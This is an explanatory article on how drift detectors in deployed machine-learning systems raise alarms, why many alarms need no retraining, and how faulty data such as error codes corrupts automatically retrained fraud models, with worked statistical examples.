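# Human review of drift alarms before automatic retraining

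## What happens between a drift alarm and a retrained model

A machine-learning model learns a rule from past records and applies it to new ones. The rule stays fixed after deployment, so its predictions can get worse as the world changes. Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in the relation it should predict. Many teams run a detector beside the model that compares new data with a reference window, a stretch of past data, and raises a drift alarm when the difference crosses a threshold.

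A drift alarm is evidence that some statistic has changed, but it doesn't establish the cause or whether a new model would do any better. Some pipelines retrain as soon as the alarm goes off. In others, a person first works out the cause and decides what to do about it. This decision is called adjudication.

### One payment's route through the pipeline

Card fraud is a good running example because the full cycle is documented. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues' *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017) describes a system modelled on the one their industrial partner ran every day.

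When a customer pays by card, the terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the status of the card, and hand-written rules block plainly fraudulent payments. The system authorises the rest. Software then adds background to each payment, such as the cardholder's average spending and the place of the last purchase, and the model uses all of this to estimate the probability of fraud. Investigators receive the highest-scoring cases, up to 100 cards a day in the study's experiments. They phone the cardholders and label each payment fraudulent or genuine.

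Almost every payment is left without a label at first. Cardholders later dispute some charges. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the system labels it genuine by default and adds it to the training data. Fraud made up about 0.2% of the more than 75 million payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, so nearly all the labels in such a training set mean only that nobody disputed the payment.

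Their system trains a new model at the end of every day, whether or not anything has changed. Stripe, a payments company, also announced daily retraining for its fraud models, according to Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. In the same system, a drift detector could instead determine when to retrain. It could track, for instance, the share of wrong predictions among payments whose labels have arrived. Card fraud researchers mostly diagnose drift from a rising error rate, according to *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019). When the rate crosses a threshold, the alarm starts a job that collects recent labelled payments and trains a challenger, the model that may replace the incumbent now in service. The challenger then takes over, either at once or after a canary, a trial on a small share of traffic, and its scores determine which cardholders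 the investigators phone.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) accounts for the time needed to train and deploy a new model. In its system model, a retraining that starts at time t produces a working model only at t + T_retrain + T_deploy, and the old model makes every prediction until then. The simulator also does not allow a second retraining while the first is under way, so a run triggered by a false alarm can delay one that the system needs.

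### Which part of the distribution moved

Write X for the features of a payment (amount, merchant, country and so on) and Y for its outcome, fraud or genuine. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of features and outcome, and it splits in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the chance of fraud given the features. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) calls this "real" drift and writes it as p_{t+1}(Y|X) ≠ p_t(Y|X). For example, if thieves start testing stolen cards with two-euro purchases at a music service, such purchases, which used to be harmless, will often be fraudulent, and the rule the model learned will be wrong about them.

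Covariate drift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, more cardholders travel in August, so more payments come from abroad, but a foreign payment of a given kind is as risky as it was in June, so the rule still holds. Total error can still rise if the model was always weak on foreign payments and now has more of them to score, but often it doesn't. Dasari found that 190 of the 428 features in a public set of 590,000 card transactions had shifted between the earlier and later halves, yet the model's performance did not consistently fall.

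Label shift is a change in P(Y), the overall share of fraud, while fraudulent payments look the same as before. This can happen when a gang buys a large batch of stolen card numbers and uses them in the usual way. By Bayes' rule, the odds of fraud then rise by the same factor for every payment. If the share of fraud goes from 0.2% to 0.4%, the odds roughly double. P(Y|X) has changed too, so label shift overlaps with concept drift here. But the ranking of payments from riskiest to safest hasn't changed, so investigators who work from the top of the list would still phone the right people.

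Measured performance can change a lot under label shift. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tracked the share of checked cards that had actually been defrauded. For all their models, this share peaked in February 2015, the month with the most defrauded cards, and was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest. A drift detector monitoring that measure could have raised an alarm in October just because there was less fraud to find.

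### Three causes and one symptom

How to respond to a drift alarm depends on whether the change is real and whether it will last, not only on which part of the distribution moved. An alarm therefore has three possible causes. A regime change is a lasting change in the world that the model should learn. A transient anomaly is a real disturbance that will pass before a retrained model is useful. A data fault is an error in collecting, joining or transforming data that alters the record without any change in the world.

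The share of the card-fraud system's alerts that are false could climb from 40% to 55% in a week, with most of the extra false alerts on payments marked as foreign. The model learned long ago that foreign payments are risky. Each of the hypothetical events below would cause this rise.

| Cause | What happened | Why false alerts rose | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime change | A foreign marketplace became a regular shop for ordinary cardholders | Honest foreign payments are now common and will stay common | Retrain on data from after the change |
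| Transient anomaly | A foreign promoter sold concert tickets for three days | Honest foreign payments were common for three days | Keep the incumbent and watch until the sale has passed |
| Data fault | A software update marks domestic shops as foreign | The payments are ordinary and the country field is wrong | Repair the field and keep the affected records out of training |

Retraining has a different effect in each of the three cases. After the regime change, the challenger correctly learns that the marketplace is safe, and false alerts fall. After the ticket sale, it learns to underestimate the risk of foreign payments in general, and it enters service once the sale is over. With the broken country field, most of the records marked foreign are really domestic, so the challenger learns to give that mark little weight. It may perform well while the fault lasts, but once engineers repair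 the field, it gives low scores to real fraud from abroad.

The broken field is hard for a detector to distinguish from real drift because it changes the relation between the recorded features and the outcome. The relation between the true features and the outcome has not changed, but the detector cannot see the true features. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about corrupted data in general. Corruption and real drift can look alike to a detector that tracks errors, but corruption does not change the relation the model should learn, so adapting to it is "an error rather than ...".

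The line between a regime change and a transient anomaly is less firm than it appears in the table, because it depends on the speed of the pipeline. A ten-day disturbance is transient for a team that needs two weeks to gather labels and release a model, but may be worth retraining on for a team that can do so overnight. Holiday shopping is even harder to classify because it passes within weeks but returns the next year. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues cite it as a standard source of drift, since cardholders buy more during the holidays and buy different things.

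### Deciding before the outcomes are known

Waiting to see which payments turn out to be fraudulent would tell the cases apart, but it is slow because of label delay, the time between a prediction and the arrival of the true outcome.

How long it takes to learn the outcome of a payment depends on which event counts as the outcome. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how long it took to block defrauded cards in a working fraud system. Only 1% were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day; the large majority took up to a week or ten days. Chargebacks, the formal reversals of disputed payments, take much longer. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT-Seq*, studied payments made in April and May 2026 through businesses served by the payment company Ant International. Of the chargebacks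 on those payments, 64.1% arrived within 30 days, 85.3% within 60, 94.4% within 90 and 99.4% within 120. They counted only chargebacks that had arrived by late October, so the true delays are, if anything, a little longer.

Other accounts fit this range. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the wait at 30 to 180 days for fraud outcomes and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the outcome is whether the borrower repays. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment companies commonly observe transactions for 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model on them.

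The delay makes the pipeline run on two clocks, as Sadeghian and colleagues put it. Statistics that need only the features of a payment are current, while those that need labels, including the error rate, extend only as far as the labels do. In the example, the jump in foreign payments is visible on the first day, but the full count of errors on those payments comes weeks later. The early count is also partial. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that error-based detectors compute their statistics only over cases with a verified outcome. If the arrival of labels doesn't depend on the model or the outcome, the estimate is only late. In card fraud, it is also skewed, because the quickest labels come from investigators, who check the payments that the model ranked as risky.

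The delay also puts wrong labels in the training data. Suppose a pipeline counts undisputed payments as genuine after a month, and its chargebacks arrive as slowly as Ant International's. Then about 36 of every 100 payments that will end in a chargeback are still undisputed at the cut-off, and they are labelled genuine unless an investigator has already caught them. This is only a rough estimate, because the one-month cut-off and the chargeback delays come from different systems. Waiting 120 days would prevent nearly all of these errors, but the training data would then include nothing from the last four months.

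Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured how much using older labels reduces fraud detection. They compared a model trained on fully labelled payments from the latest 15 days, which no real system could have, with one trained on payments from the 15 days before that. In the 2014–15 data, 31 of every 100 cards that investigators checked had fraud when they used the first model, compared with 24 when they used the second. In the 2013 data, the figures were 27 and 24.

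Whoever handles the alarm therefore has to act on incomplete evidence. Waiting for all the outcomes before retraining is effectively a decision to keep the current model for some months.

### The same response to every alarm

Detector-triggered retraining is the policy of retraining and deploying a model as soon as the drift detector fires, with no further check. Sadeghian and colleagues call it binary because the only options are to retrain or not, and they argue that most research on adapting to drift assumes it. The policy also appears in practical guides. A tutorial from MLOps Community, a site for engineers who run machine-learning systems, aims to build a training and serving pipeline that starts when the distribution of production data shifts.

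The argument for full automation is that fraudsters change their methods quickly, and an automatic response takes no staff time and works at any hour. But Snowflake, a data-platform company, tells its customers that treating drift as proof that a model needs replacing is a common mistake. It advises that the trigger should only start training, and that promotion of the new model should depend on how it performs against the current one. *ChequeMark* (2026) describes a design for detecting fraud in business cheque deposits in which an alarm only raises a request, and the relevant stakeholders must approve it before retraining begins. This part of the design was still a proposal when the paper came out.

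Critics worry that the policy treats all three rows of the table like the first. This is right when the cause is a regime change. When the cause is a ticket sale or a broken country field, the policy makes the first of the two opposite errors, learning from a bad signal.

The second error is leaving a stale model in service, and a pipeline that treats its alarms as unreliable will make it more often. The harm varied between datasets when Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested a model that they trained once and never updated. In the 2013 data, it found 20 defrauded cards per 100 checked, against 24 for a model with regular updates. In the 2014–15 data, it found 23, against 24. (One sentence in the paper puts the static model ahead, but that contradicts both the table of results and the conclusion that the data drift.) In the longer dataset, the 15-day wait for labels reduced the number of defrauded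 cards found per 100 checked by seven, from 31 to 24, and never updating the model reduced it by one more. These are averages over months of mostly gradual change, though, and a stale model could miss far more cards in the first week of a sudden new type of fraud.

Reducing the risk of retraining too soon tends to increase the risk of retraining too late, because the current model keeps scoring payments while someone examines the alarm. Dasari opens with a team whose fraud model shows an error rate climbing five percent over an afternoon. The team can retrain now, wait for stronger evidence, or wait for next week's scheduled refresh. Each day of waiting lets more fraud through if thieves have found a new method, but retraining this afternoon will train the model on faulty data if a software update has broken a field.

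## How drift detectors raise an alarm and why many alarms need no retraining

Drift detectors come in two families. Some watch the model's errors, which requires labels, and others watch only the inputs.

### Detectors that watch errors

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004, and many later detectors are variants of it. After each labelled example i, DDM computes the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard deviation:

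s_i = √( p_i(1 − p_i) / i )

It stores the values of p and s from the point where their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. Two levels then apply:

warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2·s_min

drift: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

When the sum reaches the drift level, the method trains a new model on only the examples that arrived since the warning. If a data fault caused the alarm, these examples are the most likely to be faulty. If the error falls before the sum reaches the drift level, the method treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

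Suppose a model has been wrong on 10% of its first 1,000 payments. Then s is about 0.0095, the warning level is 0.119 and the drift level is 0.128. If the error rate doubles to 20%, the warning comes after roughly 105 more labelled payments and the alarm after roughly 240. After 10,000 stable payments, the alarm would take about 640 more payments, because the new errors are averaged with many more earlier results. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), an overview of error-based detectors, lists a variant called RDDM that corrects for this loss of sensitivity.

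In the original tests, DDM's benefit depended on the model. On one artificial dataset with abrupt changes, it cut a decision tree's final error from 26.5% to 1.6%. A perceptron, the simplest of the three models, improved by at most two percentage points on any of the eight artificial datasets and got slightly worse on three. DDM raised no alarm on census records from a single date, which should contain no drift. In all these tests, each label arrived right after its prediction.

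Error rate is also a poor measure of fraud detection because fraud is so rare. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a model that passes every payment as genuine has an error rate of only 0.2%. A variant called DDM-OCI therefore applies the same test to recall on the rare class, which here is the share of frauds the model finds. This leaves a much smaller sample, since it takes about 500,000 payments to collect 1,000 frauds.

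The Page-Hinkley test adds up deviations from the average. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, apply it to a model's errors. Let x_t be 1 if prediction t was wrong and 0 if it was right, and let x̄_t be the average up to that point. The test computes

m_T = Σ (x_t − x̄_t − δ), summed from t = 1 to T

and raises an alarm when m_T exceeds its own lowest past value by more than λ. The constant δ is the size of change that the team is willing to ignore. While the error rate is steady, each term averages −δ, so the sum keeps falling and stays near its minimum. When the error rate rises by more than δ, the sum turns upward. With δ = 0.02, λ = 10 and a jump in errors from 10% to 20%, each payment adds about 0.08, and the alarm comes after about 125 payments. A larger λ gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay. The test works on other signals too.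 *NOMAD* (2025), a system that picks models for data streams, applies it to forecasting errors.

The delay also depends on how the error rate is averaged before the test. In one of Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues's simulated streams, the test took 725 examples on average to detect a change when the error rate covered the last 1,000 predictions, and 2,162 when it covered the last 5,000. When the error rate covered the entire history, the test missed the change in seven of eight combinations of stream and model. They then monitored the ratio of a short-term error rate to a long-term one. Typical delays fell from thousands of examples to hundreds, but some runs had false alarms or missed the change.

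ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses the length of its window automatically. As Bifet and Gavaldà, in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, describe it, the algorithm keeps a window W of recent values and compares older parts W₀ with newer parts W₁. It drops the older part when the two averages differ by more than

ε_cut = √( (1/2m) · ln(4|W|/δ) ), where m = 2 / (1/|W₀| + 1/|W₁|)

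Here |W| is the number of values in the window, m is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, and δ is a tolerance for false alarms (a different δ from Page-Hinkley's). With δ = 0.002 and 1,000 payments in each part, the averages must differ by almost nine percentage points for a cut. Longer windows can detect smaller differences. If the average has not changed, the probability of a cut is at most δ at each step. This guarantee is weaker than it may appear, because a detector that runs on every payment takes a great many steps.

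Evidence on how well ADWIN detects gradual drift is mixed. *LE3D* (2022), a design for drift detection on small devices, says ADWIN's growing window makes it effective against gradual drift. But in one set of Dasari's simulations, ADWIN triggered no retraining in any of 27 runs with gradual drift. Those runs used a window of 500 examples and a model that also learned from every new label, both of which make slow changes harder to detect.

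All three methods require someone to pick a threshold. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) criticises most existing detectors because their performance depends strongly on this choice. In Dasari's calibration, for example, ADWIN gave no false alarms before the drift with δ = 0.002, but with δ = 0.001 it sometimes missed an abrupt change entirely.

### Detectors that watch inputs

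The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical feature in two samples, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For a payment's amount, let F(x) be the share of payments of at most x euros. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new curves:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)| over all x

For large samples of sizes n and k, the difference is significant at the 1% level when D exceeds about 1.63·√((n + k)/(nk)). At this level, the test would raise an alarm 1% of the time if nothing had changed.

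Suppose the gap is widest at €20, with 50% of payments in the reference window and 53% of today's payments at or below that amount. D is then 0.03. With 10,000 payments in each sample, the threshold is 0.023, so the detector raises an alarm. With 1,000 in each, the threshold is 0.073, so it does not. With a million in each, the threshold is 0.0023, so a gap of a quarter of a percentage point is enough to raise an alarm. A large payment company can therefore get alarms about changes that are real but far too small to matter.

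The population stability index (PSI) works on bins, so it also suits categories such as country. If a bin held a share q of the reference data and now holds a share p, then

PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p/q), summed over the bins

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift. Here is the calculation for a week in which foreign payments became more common:

| Where the card was used | Reference share (q) | New share (p) | (p − q) · ln(p/q) |
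|---|---|---|---|
| Home country | 80% | 65% | 0.031 |
| Neighbouring countries | 15% | 20% | 0.014 |
| Elsewhere | 5% | 15% | 0.110 |
| Total (PSI) | | | 0.155 |

A team with its threshold at 0.1 would get an alarm. Most of the PSI comes from the smallest bin. The PSI would be the same whether a new marketplace, a three-day ticket sale or a broken country field had produced these shares. Unlike the KS threshold, the usual PSI cut-offs don't depend on sample size, so the PSI of a small sample can exceed them by chance.

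### What each family misses

Error detectors depend on labels, which have the delay and skew described earlier. Input detectors avoid both problems, but they don't measure P(Y|X). *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024), a study with the telecoms company Ericsson, points out that many methods presented as concept drift detectors monitor only P(X) and assume that P(Y|X) changes with it. These methods miss changes in P(Y|X) that happen while P(X) stays the same.

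The gap is especially wide in card fraud. Suppose thieves change their methods completely while honest customers carry on as before. If fraud makes up 0.2% of payments, no point on the curve F(x) can move by more than 0.002 for any feature. The KS threshold with a million payments in each sample was 0.0023, so the test would most likely raise no alarm, even though the model was trained on fraud patterns that no longer occur.

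Pham and colleagues propose a compromise called CDSeer. It groups recent data into clusters, and experts label a small sample from each, at most about 1% of the data. CDSeer trains a second model on these labels, and a standard detector such as DDM or Page-Hinkley monitors how often this model disagrees with the deployed one. On an internal Ericsson dataset, CDSeer's precision was 57.1% higher than that of the leading earlier method of this type, with 99% fewer labels. The design depends on experts who can label the chosen sample promptly. Fraud investigators could do some of this by phoning cardholders, but each call would use up part of their daily capacity.

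### How false alarms add up

A fraud model may have hundreds of features, and a monitoring system often tests each of them every day. With 200 independent features, each tested at the 1% level, there will be an average of 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day even if nothing ever changes. At least one false alarm will occur on about 87% of days (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Real features are correlated, so the false alarms come in bunches, but the average is still two a day.

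The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each feature then raises an alarm only if its result is significant at the 0.005% level, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 1%. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive. With 10,000 payments in each sample, the gap that triggers the KS test rises from 2.3 to 3.3 percentage points.

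If harmful changes are rare, most of a detector's alarms will be false, even if its false-alarm rate is modest. Suppose a harmful change occurs on 1% of days, and the detector catches 90% of these changes but gives a false alarm on 5% of the other days. In 1,000 days there are 10 harmful changes, and the detector catches 9. On the other 990 days it gives about 50 false alarms. Only 9 of the roughly 59 alarms, about 15%, are genuine.

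The alarm is still useful, since it raises the probability of a harmful change from 1% to 15%. But retraining on every alarm would be unnecessary about five times out of six, and reviewers may start to take the alarms less seriously. Catching all 10 changes would raise the share of alarms that are genuine to only 17%, while reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to nearly half.

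If a team tests the 200 features without correction and treats any significant result as an alarm, its false-alarm rate is 87%. Combining the two calculations shows that only 1.2% of the team's alarms would be genuine, even if this rule caught every harmful change, so the team would learn almost nothing from an alarm. These rates are illustrative, and a team would need a record of past alarms and their causes to estimate its own.

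### Real changes that do no harm

So far, a needless alarm has meant one that no harmful change caused, and often one that arose by chance. In the public card dataset from the previous section, the inputs did change, but the changes were mostly harmless. Before comparing retraining policies in the August 2026 preprint, Dasari screened this and four other real datasets for a shift that measurably damages a deployed model. Each dataset had to contain a learnable task, a shift over time, and a resulting loss of performance in at least three separate versions of the data stream.

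The card dataset, known as IEEE-CIS, failed the last of these tests. Dasari had identified 190 of its 428 features as shifted, using KS tests at the 0.1% level. Chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, so multiple testing can't explain the number. The size of the dataset is probably part of the reason. If the tests used all 590,000 transactions, a gap of about half a percentage point between the cumulative distributions was enough to count a feature as shifted.

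The error detector ADWIN did no better on the same data. Each simulated stream allowed a fixed number of retraining runs, and in 51 of 54 calibration settings ADWIN used them all on false alarms before the chosen drift point. Dasari's explanation is that fraud was so rare, at 3.5% of transactions, that the stream of errors was too volatile. Some of these alarms may have been responses to earlier changes, though, because nobody knows when fraud patterns changed in this dataset.

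This is weak evidence about fraud models in general because it comes from one dataset, a linear model and labels that arrived immediately. Dasari also excluded the dataset from the main experiments after it failed the screening. A more complex model might have relied more on the features that shifted. Still, the screening points to a bias in drift research. If researchers keep only the datasets in which drift does damage, their results will probably make alarms appear more useful than they are in practice. Sadeghian and colleagues add that researchers usually rate detectors by their delay and false-alarm rate, not by whether the response to the alarm did any good.

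### Alarms that wait for harm

A more direct approach is to give an alarm only when the model has become worse by more than a stated amount. Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced a sequential test of this kind in 2022, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, explain and extend it. Risk here means expected loss, which is just the error rate if every mistake counts as 1. Let R₀ be the risk under normal conditions and R̄_t the average risk over all the time steps since deployment. A shift counts as harmful if

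R̄_t > R₀ + ε_tol

where ε_tol is the loss of performance that the team will tolerate. Neither risk can be observed directly, so the test uses an upper confidence bound U₀ on the first and a lower confidence bound L_t on the second. It gives an alarm when L_t > U₀ + ε_tol. One valid choice for the margin in U₀ is √(ln(1/δ_S)/(2n₀)), where n₀ is the number of labelled cases from before deployment and δ_S is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. With 5,000 cases and δ_S = 5%, the margin is 1.7 percentage points. If the measured error was 10% and the tolerance is two points, L_t must exceed 13.7%.

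If no harmful shift ever occurs, the probability of even one false alarm during the whole deployment is at most δ_S + δ_T, where δ_T is the error allowance for the lower bound. This guarantee is much stronger than ADWIN's limit on each step. It requires no assumption about how the data shift, but it requires a bounded loss and labelled cases drawn at random from the data at each step. Fraud labels from investigators who check the highest-scoring payments aren't a random sample, so a team would need to check randomly chosen payments as well.

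The test can also be slow because R̄_t includes every good day since launch. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 1,000 steps, the average takes another 250 steps to pass 12%, and allowing for statistical uncertainty would lengthen the delay. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure to target lasting deterioration rather than momentary spikes. It should filter out some transient anomalies, but it would also give a sudden new type of fraud more time to do damage.

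Their extension reduces the need for labels. A second model supplies artificial labels for the unlabelled cases, and a small set of true labels corrects the bias this introduces, so the guarantee holds even if the second model is poor. In a test on images with increasing noise, the true risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new method gave an alarm at about step 760 and the fully labelled version at about step 800. In a question-answering test with a language model, the true risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530 respectively. Each step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The gains are modest, and Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Allowing a smaller chance would delay the alarms.

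Other researchers have tried to monitor models without labels. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a separate model to estimate the deployed model's errors and monitor those estimates. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) applies risk monitoring to models that keep adapting while in service. Zhang and colleagues object that label-free methods depend on hard-to-verify assumptions about the deployed model's calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities match real frequencies. A label-free monitor raised no alarm in their image test, although they were comparing it with their own method.

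The test from Prinster and colleagues (2025) adapts to mild covariate shift without raising an alarm. When it detects a harmful shift, it also aims to classify the shift as concept drift or extreme covariate drift.

Context-aware drift detection filters out changes that the team expects. It compares new data with reference data from similar circumstances, such as foreign payments with earlier foreign payments. A summer rise in travel causes no alarm if the foreign payments resemble those of previous months. If a software fault marks domestic shops as foreign, the mix of amounts and merchants among "foreign" payments will change, and the method may detect this. The team has to choose the contexts in advance, and the reference data must contain enough examples of each. The method does not measure harm, so an unexpected but harmless change can still raise an alarm.

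Even when an alarm correctly signals harm, the model may need a repair instead of retraining, as with the broken country field. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case, which reproduces both population changes and faults in the feature pipeline on older labeled data. The method then estimates the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In experiments with simulated faults on real datasets, separating population changes from pipeline faults generally made both estimates more accurate.

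## How faulty data damages a model that retrains automatically

As with the broken country field, a model that retrains on faulty records can keep making mistakes after engineers repair the feed.

### The −1 outage at Google

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built to check its training data. Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems* retells the real outage behind that paper's main example.

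Google trained the model every day, using software that joined the previous day's queries with their labels to make new training data. One feature was an integer requested from another system through a remote procedure call. This call began to fail for some queries, returning the error code −1 instead of the feature's value.

The model treated −1 as an ordinary number and made its predictions from it. The same −1 then went into the training data next to the correct label, so the next model learned from records with a false input. While the call kept failing, each day's queries added more of these records, and the resulting model did badly on the affected part of the data. Colyer writes that it "quickly learns to predict -1", a phrase that isn't in the original paper and is a little misleading, because the feature was an input and the model learned how much weight to give a −1.

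Nothing crashed, because −1 is a valid integer. Text in that field would probably have stopped the training job, but a model can compute a score from any number. Averages over all queries would also have shown little. If a fault affects 5% of queries and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 80%, overall accuracy falls only to 89.5%. The people who ran the model didn't run the system that supplied the feature, so they could see the failure only through side effects, such as −1 becoming more common in one part of the data.

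A routine test of the new model could easily miss such a fault too. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes pipelines at Meta that set aside a small part of the newest data, train on the rest, and release the new model if it does well on that small part. A fault in the training records is probably in the test records as well, so the model passes and then does worse in production. These pipelines retrain every few hours or days, and engineers often need longer than that to find a bug and deploy a fix. If a pipeline retrained every six hours and the repair took two days, eight models in a row would learn from faulty data.

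Detailed first-hand accounts of the whole loop seem rare, perhaps because companies seldom publish their outages. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) reports a more recent failure that was just as quiet, though it does not show a model learning from faulty data. A production model that recommended departure airports lost one of its data sources and started returning the most popular airport in the dataset. Three teams shared the system, one each for the front end, the model and the data, and there was a gap in ownership between them.

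Switching off retraining would prevent the loop, but the model could lose its advantage over simpler methods. The same work reports experiments comparing production systems that had no retraining schedule with simple, cheap baselines. The systems had done well against baselines when they were new, but in most of these comparisons the baseline did at least as well.

### What a model learns from an error code

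Suppose a fraud model uses a single feature, the number of payments a card has made in the past hour. Half of all payments come from quiet cards, which have made one payment in that hour, and half from busy cards, which have made five. Fraud affects 2 in 1,000 payments on quiet cards and 10 in 1,000 on busy ones. A linear model trained on correct records learns a weight of 2, so it predicts 2x frauds per 1,000 payments, where x is the feature.

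Now the lookup fails at random for a quarter of payments and returns −1. The affected payments are an even mix of quiet and busy cards, so their average fraud rate is 6 per 1,000. A challenger trained on this data by least squares learns the line 4 + x, whose weight of 1 is half the correct value.

| Recorded value of x | Actual frauds per 1,000 | Incumbent's prediction | Challenger's prediction |
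|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| −1 (failed lookup) | 6 on average | −2 | 3 |

The incumbent's prediction for a failed lookup is not a possible rate, but it still ranks these payments at the bottom, where no investigator would see them. The challenger's prediction is closer to the true risk. During the fault, the mean squared error against each payment's true risk is 20 for the incumbent and 10 for the challenger, so a fair comparison on current data would favour the challenger. After the repair, the incumbent's error falls to 0, but the challenger's falls only to 5.

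Retraining is a reasonable response if nobody ever repairs the feed. In two tests by Sadeghian and colleagues, where the corruption lasted until the end of the data, the policies that kept retraining made the most correct predictions. This is weak evidence for learning from corrupt records, because in one of them the detector-triggered policy had finished all its retraining before the corruption began.

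With only one feature, the challenger still scores busy cards higher than quiet ones once the feed is repaired. With more features, it can score a riskier payment below a safer one. Suppose foreign payments have 6 extra frauds per 1,000 and are equally common among quiet cards, busy cards and failed lookups. The challenger learns this second weight correctly. A domestic payment on a busy card has a true risk of 10 per 1,000, and a foreign payment on a quiet card has a true risk of 8, but the challenger scores them 9 and 11. Investigators with time for only one call would therefore phone the holder of the quiet card, whose payment is less likely to be fraudulent.

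There is a general formula for the one-feature case. If a random share f of records has the constant c in place of the true value, least squares gives the weight

b = β / (1 + f·(μ − c)²/σ²)

where β is the correct weight and μ and σ² are the true mean and variance of the feature. In the example, μ is 3 and σ² is 4, so b = 2 / (1 + 0.25 × 16/4) = 1.

The damage depends on the number of faulty records and on how far the error code is from the feature's average. A code of 3 would leave the weight unchanged. A code of −999 on just one record in 1,000 would reduce the weight from 2 to about 0.008, so the feature would have almost no effect on the model's predictions. But a simple range check would catch −999 immediately, while −1 can pass as a legitimate value.

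A decision tree, by contrast, can give −1 its own branch and keep the correct rule for the other values, in which case it works well again after the repair. This doesn't work if the fault produces a value that also occurs in correct data. If failed lookups returned 1, a fifth of the payments recorded as 1 would really come from busy cards, and the tree would estimate the fraud rate of quiet cards at 3.6 per 1,000 instead of 2.

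Faults often don't affect data at random, either. At Google, the call failed for one part of the data. If the affected payments in the fraud example all came from a country with a lot of fraud, −1 would identify that country, and the model would learn to treat −1 as risky. Fixing the fault would remove the −1 values, and the model could then underestimate the country's risk.

Shankar and colleagues illustrate this second drop with a Facebook release with broken sound. Features about audio are wrong for everyone who has updated the app, so a model that ranks posts gets worse. When engineers fix the sound, its rankings get worse again because the model has by then learned from the wrong values.

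That example is hypothetical, but they also report a real audio bug at Instagram. A model's performance had dropped significantly, and no one had found the cause after several days. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most of them looked abnormal in at least one respect. The cause became clear when a tool grouped related features, because many features in the most abnormal group were about audio. Instagram's models in the study retrained often and automatically, so some versions had probably learned from the faulty features before anyone found the bug.

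### What faulty records do to the detector

Faulty data can affect the drift detector as well as the model, because the detector compares new data with a reference window that may contain faulty records. Depending on how the team updates this window, the detector can stop raising alarms while the fault continues or keep raising them after the repair.

A rolling window can make a drift detector stop giving alarms. Shankar and colleagues describe a rule that compares each day's value of a statistic with the average of the previous seven days and gives an alarm if the two differ by more than a set number of standard deviations, say three. Suppose −1 normally appears on about 1% of payments, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and a fault raises this to 25%. On the first day, the new value is 120 standard deviations above the average, so the detector gives an alarm.

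On the second day, the window holds six normal days and one faulty one. Its average is 4.4% and its standard deviation is 8.4 percentage points, so another day at 25% is only about 2.4 standard deviations from the average. The detector raises no alarm, even though nobody has fixed the fault. A bigger fault would also go undetected, because one extreme day in seven raises the standard deviation so much that a second day at the same level is always about 2.4 standard deviations from the average.

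After a week, the window contains only faulty days. If engineers then repair the feed, the return to 1% sets off an alarm, and a pipeline that retrains on every alarm will retrain when its latest week of data is all faulty.

The opposite problem can arise if the pipeline replaces the reference window only when it deploys a new model. Suppose it retrains during the fault and adopts the new training data, with −1 on 25% of payments, as the reference. The detector sees no difference while the fault lasts. After the repair, the share falls to 1%, and the population stability index is

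(0.01 − 0.25) · ln(0.01/0.25) + (0.99 − 0.75) · ln(0.99/0.75) ≈ 0.84

This is far above the usual limit of 0.25, so the detector raises an alarm about healthy data every day until someone replaces the reference window. Retraining on data from after the repair would solve the problem. But if labels arrive late, the newest labelled payments may still come from the time of the fault, and retraining would then produce another faulty model and reference window.

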